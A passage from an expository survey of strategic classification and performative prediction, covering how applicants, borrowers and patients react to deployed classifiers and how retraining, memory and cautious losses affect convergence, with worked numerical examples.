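The probability of passing affects the size of the gain but not whether it is positive, so a classifier with higher precision can be worse for candidates. Suppose 50 of 100 candidates are qualified and the test costs 0.5. A classifier that passes ten people, all qualified, gives candidates a total gain of 10 − 5 = 5. One that passes 60 people, 45 of them qualified, has a precision of only 75% but gives a total gain of 45 − 30 = 15.

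Firms usually train for accuracy instead, and Horowitz and colleagues show how the two are related. If a group's share of qualified candidates is μ and c is at least 0.5, the group is certain to apply when accuracy for that group is at least 1 − μ(1/c − 1), and certain to stay out when it is below 1 − μ. The accuracy needed to guarantee that a group applies is therefore higher when a smaller share of its members is qualified. With c = 0.7, it is 79% for μ = 50% and about 90% for μ = 24%.

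#### How a firm can choose its applicants

A firm that understands this can decide who applies. If a group's share of qualified candidates is below c, the firm can keep the group out with a policy of passing all its members. The published precision for that group then equals its share of qualified candidates, which is too low to make the test worthwhile. The policy looks generous, but the firm never has to test anyone in the group because none of them apply.

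To limit this power, Horowitz and colleagues propose statistical parity, which requires the classifier to pass the same share of every group. A group's precision is then the overall precision multiplied by μ/μ̄, where μ̄ is the share of qualified candidates in the whole population. Suppose the overall precision is 60% and μ̄ is 30%. A group with μ = 36% has a precision of 72%, and a group with μ = 24% has a precision of 48%. If c = 0.5, only the first group applies. The firm can raise or lower every group's precision, but it can't attract a group while keeping out one with a higher share of qualified candidates.

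The authorities could then subsidise the test for a group they want to help. In this example, a subsidy of 0.02 would be enough for the second group to apply, unless the firm lowered its precision in response.

#### The experiments

Horowitz and colleagues tested these ideas on two public datasets with simulated applications. They divided the adult dataset, which records people's incomes, into four groups by race, and a bank's customer data into ten groups by job. The table shows the results for c = 0.7, averaged over ten random splits of the data. Accuracy is measured only on those who apply.

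| Training method | Adult: accuracy | Adult: groups applying (of 4) | Bank: accuracy | Bank: groups applying (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.2% | 3.0 | 80.9% | 5.4 |
| Ordinary training, then a tuned threshold | 87.4% | 2.1 | 90.0% | 1.5 |
| Training that anticipates who will apply | 91.1% | 1.1 | 90.1% | 1.8 |
| The same, without the group as a feature | 86.0% | 2.5 | 87.9% | 6.7 |
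| The same, with statistical parity | 86.5% | 0.6 | 87.3% | 0.9 |

Only 24% of people in the adult data and 16% in the bank data count as qualified, so a classifier that rejected everyone would be right about 76% and 84% of the whole population, respectively. Differences of a few percentage points are substantial compared with those baselines.

The method that anticipates applications is the most accurate, but it achieves this by leaving only one or two groups in the pool, so many qualified people never apply. Ordinary training does not account for the cost of the test. As a result, nobody applied in some splits of the bank data, and at c = 0.8 nobody applied in any split.

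In the adult data, statistical parity largely restored the order of the groups, but on average less than one group applied, so in some splits nobody did. Statistical parity limits the firm's choice of whom to exclude but doesn't ensure that anyone applies. In the bank data, removing the group from the features kept many more groups applying but lowered accuracy by about two percentage points.

The firm in this model trains on a sample that includes every group, so it loses no information when a group stays out. If it retrained only on applicants, it could not discover that an excluded group had changed, and the exclusion could become permanent.

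### Choosing among several services

People can also look for a provider whose classifier already approves them. *Strategic Usage in a Multi-Learner Setting* (Shekhtman and Dean, 2024) gives the example of digital lenders that offer small loans through mobile phones. Borrowers can't change their features, but they can choose a lender that approves them, and each lender sees data only from its own users. Borrowers leave a lender to get a positive decision, not because its predictions are inaccurate, so an unqualified borrower prefers a lender that approves them by mistake.

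#### Why retraining can oscillate

Shekhtman and Dean show that lenders may never settle on a good rule if they train only on their current users. Their example has two lenders and five borrowers, and each borrower has two features.

| Borrower | Features | Qualified? |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | (1, 1) | Yes |
| C | (1, −1) | No |
| D | (−1, 1) | No |
| E | (−1, −1) | No |

Lender 1 starts by approving anyone whose first feature is positive, and lender 2 starts by approving anyone whose second feature is positive. A and B use both lenders equally. C goes to lender 1, D goes to lender 2, and E uses neither.

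Lender 1 now sees that C, whose second feature is negative, is unqualified, so it retrains and approves anyone whose second feature is positive. Lender 2 learns from D to look at the first feature instead. The lenders have swapped rules, so C and D swap lenders, and at the next retraining both lenders return to their previous rules. The cycle repeats forever, although every borrower except E has been in both lenders' data at some point.

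#### How memory restores convergence

The cycle ends if the lenders keep some weight on past data. Each lender then trains on both C and D, and learns to approve only people like A and B. In the simulation, both lenders' losses dropped to zero after the second round, and C and D stopped applying.

Shekhtman and Dean prove that with any positive weight on the past, the services reach a zero-loss state after finitely many rounds and stay there. In this state, each service classifies all its users correctly, and no unqualified person uses any of them. This happens because a service never again misclassifies someone it has already seen, and there are only finitely many pairs of users and services, so new users can cause only finitely many corrections. The result requires that some classifier is correct for everyone, and that services don't change a classifier that is working. Without the second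 condition, a service that had never seen any unqualified people could switch to a classifier that approves them.

Shekhtman and Dean found the same pattern with real and realistic data. In one simulation, people with genuine or forged banknotes chose among five banks. Without memory, two of the banks were still exchanging users after ten rounds, but with memory the system settled after four. In another, people tried to open accounts at five banks, some of them fraudulently. Without memory, the banks kept attracting fraudsters, but with memory all the fraudsters had left by the seventh round. For this second simulation, they first removed the cases that a linear classifier got wrong, so it doesn't show what would happen if some fraudsters looked exactly like honest customers.

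Memory corrects wrong approvals but not necessarily wrong rejections. A person who is wrongly approved uses the service and so reveals the mistake, but a qualified person rejected by every service uses none of them, so no service finds out. The definition of a zero-loss state allows this because it counts errors only on people who use a service. A service that started by rejecting everyone would meet the definition, and it would have no users, no data and no reason to change. In their simulations with bank data, Shekhtman and Dean avoided this by giving each service one qualified and one unqualified user as seed data.

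## Performative prediction: when the model shapes the population it learns from

People who change their features or switch lenders change the data that a classifier learns from next. Performative prediction covers these reactions and every other way a deployed model changes the population it makes predictions about. A bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Drivers switch to a road that is predicted to be clear, and it fills up. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced the framework.

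### The distribution map

Let θ be a model's parameters. The distribution map D assigns to each θ the population D(θ) that results when the learner deploys that model, where a population is a distribution of features and outcomes. Strategic classification is one source of such a map. There, D(θ) is a fixed population with each person's features replaced by the ones they would present to the classifier θ and their outcomes unchanged. The framework does not require an explanation of why people react, and the learner usually doesn't know the map in advance.

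The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the population that results from deploying it. Perdomo and colleagues define two goals for the learner.

- A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. Each rival is scored on the population that the rival would bring about.
- A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the population that this model brings about. All rivals are scored on that one population.

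The two can differ, as a version of Perdomo and colleagues' coin-flip example shows. Suppose half of a film site's visitors are action fans. Without any predictions, 70% of fans and 30% of other visitors would finish a certain film. The site predicts a probability of 50% + θ for fans and 50% − θ for the others, and these predictions raise the fans' rate by a fifth of θ and lower the others' rate by the same amount. If the site predicts 75% for fans, θ is 25 points, so their rate rises by 5 points, from 70% to 75%.

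| Model | Prediction for fans | Fans who then finish the film | Average squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted before anyone saw a prediction | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The stable model's predictions come true exactly. The optimal model's predictions are exaggerated and off by six points, but they push both groups towards behaviour that is easier to predict, which lowers the risk by more than the error raises it. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) calls these two ways of lowering the risk "learning", which fits the current population better, and "steering", which moves the population to where it is easier to predict.

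Stable models have been compared to echo chambers, because the data a stable model produces never contradict it. A learner can check for stability by collecting new data, retraining and seeing whether the model changes. It can't check for optimality this way, because its data don't show how people would react to a model it has never deployed.

### Why repeated retraining can settle down

The usual response to a shifting population is to retrain on the latest data, deploy the new model and repeat. In the film example, each retraining sets θ to 0.2 plus a fifth of its previous value. Starting from 0, θ goes to 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, and approaches the stable value of 0.25.

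Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model whenever

εβ/γ < 1

The three quantities measure different things.

- The sensitivity, ε, measures how strongly people react. If two models are a distance of 1 apart, their populations differ by at most ε. The difference between two populations is the average distance by which one would have to move people's data to turn one population into the other.
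- The smoothness, β, measures how much one person's influence on the fit can change when that person's data change. Influence here means the slope of the loss as the parameters vary.
- The strong convexity, γ, measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and so how firmly the data hold the fitted model in place.

The proof has three steps. Suppose the learner deploys two models that are a distance d apart.

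1. The two populations differ by at most εd.
2. At the model that fits one population best, the slope of that population's loss is zero. The slope of the other population's loss at the same point is then at most βεd.
3. The slope of the loss changes by at least γ for each unit of distance from the minimum, so the model that fits the other population best is at most βεd/γ away.

One round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If this ratio is below 1, repeated retraining converges to the same stable model from any starting point. In the film example only outcomes shift, β and γ are both 2, and ε is 0.2, so each retraining cuts the distance to the stable model to a fifth.

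When people react only weakly to the model, the stable model is also close to the optimal one. Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable model and an optimal model are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the most the loss can change when a person's data move by 1.

All three conditions are needed. If the loss is linear in the parameters, so that γ is 0, Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which retraining alternates between 1 and −1 forever, however weakly the population reacts to the model. Retraining can also fail when decisions depend on a threshold. Schools in Wisconsin give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, and the graduation rate jumps at that point. Suppose, as an extreme version, that every student with a prediction below 50% gets help and graduates, while the rest get no help and don't graduate. Then no stable model exists, and a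 school that retrains on only the latest year will predict 0, then 1, then 0, and be completely wrong every time.

The school would do much better by predicting the average of all past outcomes. This average settles near 50%, where the squared loss is about 0.25 per student, the lowest possible. Orabona's bound for the guessing game applies, so regret against the best fixed prediction over a million rounds is at most about 59.

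*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) shows that this is a general pattern. If a learner has sublinear regret, picking one of its T models at random after T rounds gives a mixture that is stable up to an error of regret divided by T, whatever the distribution map is. In the school example the error is at most 0.00006. The result matters most when people react strongly, because finding a single stable model can be computationally intractable when εβ/γ is above 1. Using older data also helps ordinary retraining. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining on a mixture of data from several deployments converges for a wider range of problems than retraining on the latest data, and it converged faster in the paper's experiments.

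People may also think ahead, responding to the model they expect after everyone else has responded to the current one (Zhu, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner, 2025, *Look-Ahead Reasoning on Learning Platforms*). If εβ/γ is 0.5, each retraining at least halves the distance to the stable model when everybody responds to the current model, and at least quarters it when everybody thinks one step ahead. The stable model is the same in both cases, so thinking ahead does not benefit people in the long run. They can benefit by coordinating, since a large enough group can change the model.

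### Opting in as a distribution map

We can put selective feedback into this framework by describing each person with features, an outcome and a flag that is 1 if the learner sees the outcome and 0 otherwise. The distribution map then gives the joint distribution of all three. In the small model, the distribution of outcomes is fixed, and the learner affects only how often the flag is 1. If the app's predictions influenced when patients went back to work, they would affect the outcomes as well.

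The flag makes it necessary to decide whose loss counts. Take the earlier example in which half of the population has outcome 1, half has outcome 0, and a group leaves when its error is above 0.5. (The calculations in this part are illustrations, not published theorems.)

| Prediction | Who reveals | Loss among those who reveal | Loss over everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Both groups | 0.25 | 0.25 |
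| 1 | The group with outcome 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0 | The group with outcome 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

The predictions 0, 0.5 and 1 are all stable for a learner that retrains on the outcomes it sees, because retraining returns the same number. Measured over everyone, predicting 0 or 1 has twice the loss of predicting 0.5. Measured only over the people who reveal their outcomes, 0 and 1 have zero loss and are performatively optimal, although each drives away half of the population. The bound on the distance between stable and optimal models doesn't apply here, because a whole group leaves at once when its error passes 0.5, and no finite ε can describe that jump.

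### A map that needs a memory

Performative prediction is also an imperfect fit because Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe the distribution map as stateless, meaning that the same model always produces the same population. In the small model, an app that predicts 20 days might have 25 reports or 100. Its error estimate would be twice as large with 25, so a different number of patients would opt in even though the prediction is the same. The map therefore has to depend on n, the number of reports, as well as on the prediction.

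*Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) replaces the distribution map with a transition map, which gives the next population as a function of both the deployed model and the current population. One motivating case is groups that hear about a new lending rule at different speeds. This memory makes retraining harder to stabilise. In one of the paper's examples, outcomes equal 1 plus ε times the model plus ε times the previous outcome. Under squared loss, retraining converges only if ε is below 1/2, whereas without memory it converges if ε is below 1. At ε = 0.6, the distance between successive models shrinks by 40% per round without memory but grows by 20% per round with it.

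Their results also require that all starting populations end up in the same state if the learner keeps deploying one model. The small model does not meet this condition, because a learner with four outcomes can stall while one with five keeps improving.

If the published error estimate counted as one of the model's parameters, the map would have no memory, since people react only to the published figure. But the framework allows a learner to deploy any model at any time, and an honest app can publish an error of 1 day only after it has 100 reports. The app's history would then determine which models it could honestly deploy. If the learner could choose the figure freely, it would have an incentive to misstate its error.

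The state can also be the make-up of the user base. In *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (Saig and Rosenfeld, 2025), groups that get more accurate predictions grow and the others shrink. Suppose a fixed classifier is right for 90% of group A and 80% of group B, and the two groups start at equal size. Its overall accuracy rises from 85% towards 90% only because group A's share grows. If the learner retrains with unlimited data and computing power, a state in which both groups survive may exist, but a small disturbance is enough to end it. Saig and Rosenfeld found that such a state can be stable when the learner has limited data or uses the simplified loss functions that engineers normally use. They also point out that all surviving groups get equal accuracy in equilibrium, so an auditor may find equal accuracy because some groups have already left.

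*Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) allows the map to change for reasons unrelated to the learner, and measures regret against a sequence of stable or optimal models that changes with the map. In the small model, however, the map changes because of the learner's own record, so a better learner would have faced different opt-in rates from the start.

### What a deployment reveals

Repeated retraining is designed to find a stable model, so it can have linear regret. In the film example, the stable model's loss is about 0.0042 above the optimum in every round, which adds up to about 4,200 over a million rounds. To do better, a learner has to find out how people would react to models it has not yet deployed. Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner's *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (2022) analyses how quickly it can do so. Their performative regret is the difference between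 the deployed model's performative risk and the optimal model's, summed over all rounds. It corresponds to Stackelberg regret in strategic classification, since the comparison accounts for how people would react to the optimal model.

This resembles a bandit problem with one action for each model, except that the learner sees more than the loss of the model it deployed. It gets a sample from the shifted population, and because it knows the loss function, it can compute the loss of any other model on that sample. Jagadeesan and colleagues call this performative feedback. The only remaining unknown is how much the population would move if the learner deployed the other model instead. That move changes the loss by at most s times the distance between the two models, where s is ε multiplied by the Lipschitz constant L from above.

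Suppose the learner deploys model A and measures a loss of 0.20. Model B would have had a loss of 0.50 on the same data. If the two models are a distance of 1 apart and s is 0.1, model B's performative risk must be between 0.40 and 0.60, so the learner can rule it out without deploying it. A bandit learner would know only A's loss of 0.20. If changing a model's parameters by 1 can change the loss on a fixed population by up to 1, then B's risk could be anything between 0 and 1.

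Jagadeesan and colleagues' algorithm turns this into a search that proceeds in phases.

1. It lays a grid over all the models that it has not ruled out.
2. It deploys a model from the grid for long enough to measure losses to within a set tolerance.
3. For every remaining model, it updates the lowest and highest performative risk that fit the data. It drops a model if its lowest possible risk is above the highest possible risk of some other model, with a margin for sampling error.
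4. It removes any grid point that has no remaining models near it, and moves on to the next one.
5. When the grid is used up, it halves the tolerance and starts again with a finer grid.

Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the regret is at most

√T + T^((d+1)/(d+2)) × s^(d/(d+2))

Here d, the zooming dimension, describes how many models are nearly optimal and is at most the number of parameters. The √T term comes from sampling error, which remains even if nobody reacts to the model. The other term comes from exploring how people react to different models, and it disappears as s goes to 0. The table compares this bound with the one for a standard bandit algorithm over a million rounds, for d = 2 and a loss that changes by at most 1 when the parameters move by 1.

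| Strength of the shift (s) | Performative feedback | Bandit feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,600 | 44,700 |
| 0.1 | 11,000 | 33,200 |
| 0.01 | 4,200 | 31,800 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 31,600 |

Even when the population barely reacts to the deployed model, a bandit learner still has to try many models to learn their losses. A learner with performative feedback could learn about all of them from a single deployment.

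The algorithm requires the value of s, but the methods in *Parameter-Free Algorithms for Performative Regret Minimization under Decision-Dependent Distributions* (2024) don't require such constants. If the model shifts everyone's data by a fixed linear function of its parameters, as when people respond to a linear score at a quadratic cost, Jagadeesan and colleagues reduce the regret to order √T.

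### Seeing only the people who opt in

All of this assumes that the learner gets a fair sample from the whole shifted population after each deployment. If people opt in at a constant rate p regardless of their outcomes, the damage is small. Each round's sample shrinks to a fraction p of its full size, which for d = 2 multiplies the exploration term of the bound by (1/p)^(1/4) and the sampling term by (1/p)^(1/2). With an opt-in rate of 10%, these factors are about 1.8 and 3.2.

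The search can become slow or get stuck if people opt in according to how accurate the deployed model is. It sometimes deploys a model that is probably poor to learn about nearby models, and it assumes that a poor model will yield as much data as a good one. With the tolerances from the stall example, a measurement would take five times as long for a model with an error of 0.4 and would never finish for one with an error of 0.5. The learner would also need to know in advance which models are too poor to measure.

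If opting in depends on the outcome, the algorithm can permanently discard the best model. In the earlier example, half the patients are back at work within a month, and patients reveal a 1 with probability 0.8 and a 0 with probability 0.2. On the revealed outcomes, a prediction of 0.8 has a squared loss of 0.16 and a prediction of 0.5 has a loss of 0.25. Over all patients, the losses are 0.34 and 0.25. If the predictions don't affect anybody's recovery, s is 0, and the algorithm would rule out 0.5 as soon as its tolerance was small enough. It never reconsiders a model it has ruled out, so its regret would grow by 0.09 per round from then on.

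### Retraining on accepted applicants

Valdrighi and colleagues study how retraining goes wrong when the learner, such as a lender, sees only some outcomes, and how to limit the damage. In each round of their protocol, the learner deploys a model, and the population responds with new features and outcomes. The learner sees everyone's features, scores each person and accepts those who score at least τ. It then sees outcomes only for the people it accepted.

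They show that retraining on accepted people can fail completely even if nobody reacts to the model. Suppose a feature is −1 for 90% of applicants and +1 for the other 10%, and all of them would repay. The model's score is θ times the feature, for some θ between 0 and a maximum B, and a logistic curve turns the score into a probability of repayment. The lender accepts scores of 0 or more. With complete data, the best choice is θ = 0, which gives everyone a probability of 50%, because any positive θ would raise the prediction for the 10% but lower it for the 90%.

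Now suppose the lender starts with any positive θ. It accepts only applicants with +1, sees that all of them repay, and concludes that θ should be as large as possible. One retraining moves θ to B, where it stays. This is as far from the stable model as the parameter range allows. With B = 3, the lender predicts a 5% chance of repayment for 90% of its applicants, although all of them would repay. Its average loss is 2.75, compared with 0.69 at θ = 0.

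#### A cautious loss for the people who were rejected

The remedy is to keep the rejected applicants in the training data and assume the worst about them. Suppose that the learner knows a lower limit l and an upper limit u for the probability that a person with certain features has a positive outcome. Limits of 0 and 1 are always correct. The expected loss is a linear function of this probability, so its highest value is at one of the limits. Valdrighi and colleagues use a smooth approximation to this highest value,

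loss if the outcome is 0 + log(e^(lΔ) + e^(uΔ))

where Δ is the loss if the outcome is 1 minus the loss if it is 0. The approximation is never too low, and it preserves the strong convexity that retraining relies on. For accepted applicants, the learner uses the actual loss.

This works well in the two-point example. With limits of 0 and 1 for the rejected applicants, a direct calculation gives θ ≈ 0.105 instead of 3, and an average loss of 0.74. The assumed defaults among rejected applicants offset most of the accepted applicants' effect on θ.

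Valdrighi and colleagues bound how far the cautious learner can drift. For logistic regression, one cautious retraining and one retraining with all the outcomes give models that are at most

κ = (R/γ) × (average of u − l over everyone, counting accepted people as 0)

apart, where R is the largest possible size of a person's features. If few people are rejected or the limits are tight, κ is small. Retraining with all the outcomes would multiply the distance to the stable model by at most η = εβ/γ, and the missing outcomes add at most κ each time. In the long run the distance is at most κ + ηκ + η²κ + …, which equals κ/(1 − η). With κ = 0.1, this is 0.2 for η = 0.5 and 1 for η = 0.9, so a population that reacts strongly magnifies the error from missing outcomes. The theorem keeps the learner near the stable model but doesn't prove that it ever settles.

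The learner can tighten the limits if it knows how quickly the probability of repayment can change between similar applicants. If the probability changes by at most 0.15 per point of credit score, and 60% of accepted applicants with a given score repay, then the repayment rate for rejected applicants one point lower must be between 45% and 75%. Each new deployment may accept people with new combinations of features, so the limits can only get tighter.

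#### The lending experiments

Valdrighi and colleagues tested the method on simulated applicants based on American credit scores, with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds. After each deployment, scores rose for people with a better than even chance of repaying and fell for everyone else, by an amount that depended on the model's prediction. The training loss also penalized scoring Black and white applicants differently.

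The average gap between the limits for rejected applicants quickly fell to about 0.1, then to 0.08. After 400 rounds, the cautious learner's distance to the stable model was 0.212, the smallest of the methods that didn't see every outcome. Its loss was close to that of a learner that saw them all. Training on accepted applicants alone ended further from the stable model, and adding data from the previous two deployments barely changed this, because those data also left out the rejected applicants. A standard correction that weights people by their chance of acceptance diverged, because it requires everyone to have some chance and many people have none under a fixed threshold.

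The method needs to know how fast repayment changes with the score, and a lender cannot learn this from accepted applicants alone. In simulations by Valdrighi and colleagues, errors in this rate of change had little effect on loss. A rate 50% too high raised the distance from the stable model to 0.282, and one 50% too low reduced it to 0.159, but the average loss was 0.336 in both cases, the same as with the correct rate. With the low rate, however, the guarantee no longer holds, because the true probability may lie outside the limits. When they estimated the rate from 2,000 applicants accepted at random, they got 0.287, almost twice the true value of 0.15. The distance rose to 0.363, but the loss rose by only 0.001. Distance from the stable model is therefore a poor guide to loss in this setting. The simulations used very large samples, and the theorems assume that the learner knows its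 accepted population exactly.

### If the individual decides

In this protocol the lender's threshold determines which outcomes it sees. The lender knows the rule, and the rule depends only on features that it can see. The health app has neither advantage, so only parts of the method carry over. (The figures that follow are again illustrations.)

Using the actual loss for people who reveal their outcomes and a worst-case loss for everyone else still works, as long as the limits hold for the people who don't reveal. Limits of 0 and 1 always hold. The distance bound also still holds. For a squared loss on a yes-or-no outcome, κ is at most the share of people who don't reveal.

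The step that tightens the limits fails if patients decide whether to report based on their outcomes. Accepted and rejected applicants with nearly the same credit score differ only in which side of the threshold they are on, so one group's repayment rate is a good guide to the other's. But when two patients have identical records, one may have reported because they recovered, while the other stayed silent because they did not. In the example with reveal probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, half of the patients stay silent, and the true share of ones is 0.5.

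| Treatment of the silent half | Prediction | Regret over a million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.80 | 90,000 |
| Worst-case loss with limits of 0 and 1 | 0.62 | 14,400 |
| Worst-case loss with limits taken from similar patients who reported | 0.80 | 90,000 |

If the app has no features that distinguish the patients, the method estimates from the reports that exactly 80% of the silent patients are also back at work. Both limits become 0.8, and the method reproduces the bias it should prevent. The wide limits do better here, but regret is still linear. They wouldn't always do better, because if the true share were 0.9, which fits the same record, the prediction of 0.8 would be closer.

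The lender got a usable estimate by accepting a few thousand applicants at random, but that method has no exact counterpart for patients either. Random reminders come closest, but the limits stay wide for those who ignore them.

If patients decide whether to report based only on accuracy, the app has no bias to correct, but it may have too few reports. The distance bound ignores sampling error, so it doesn't help a learner that has stalled.
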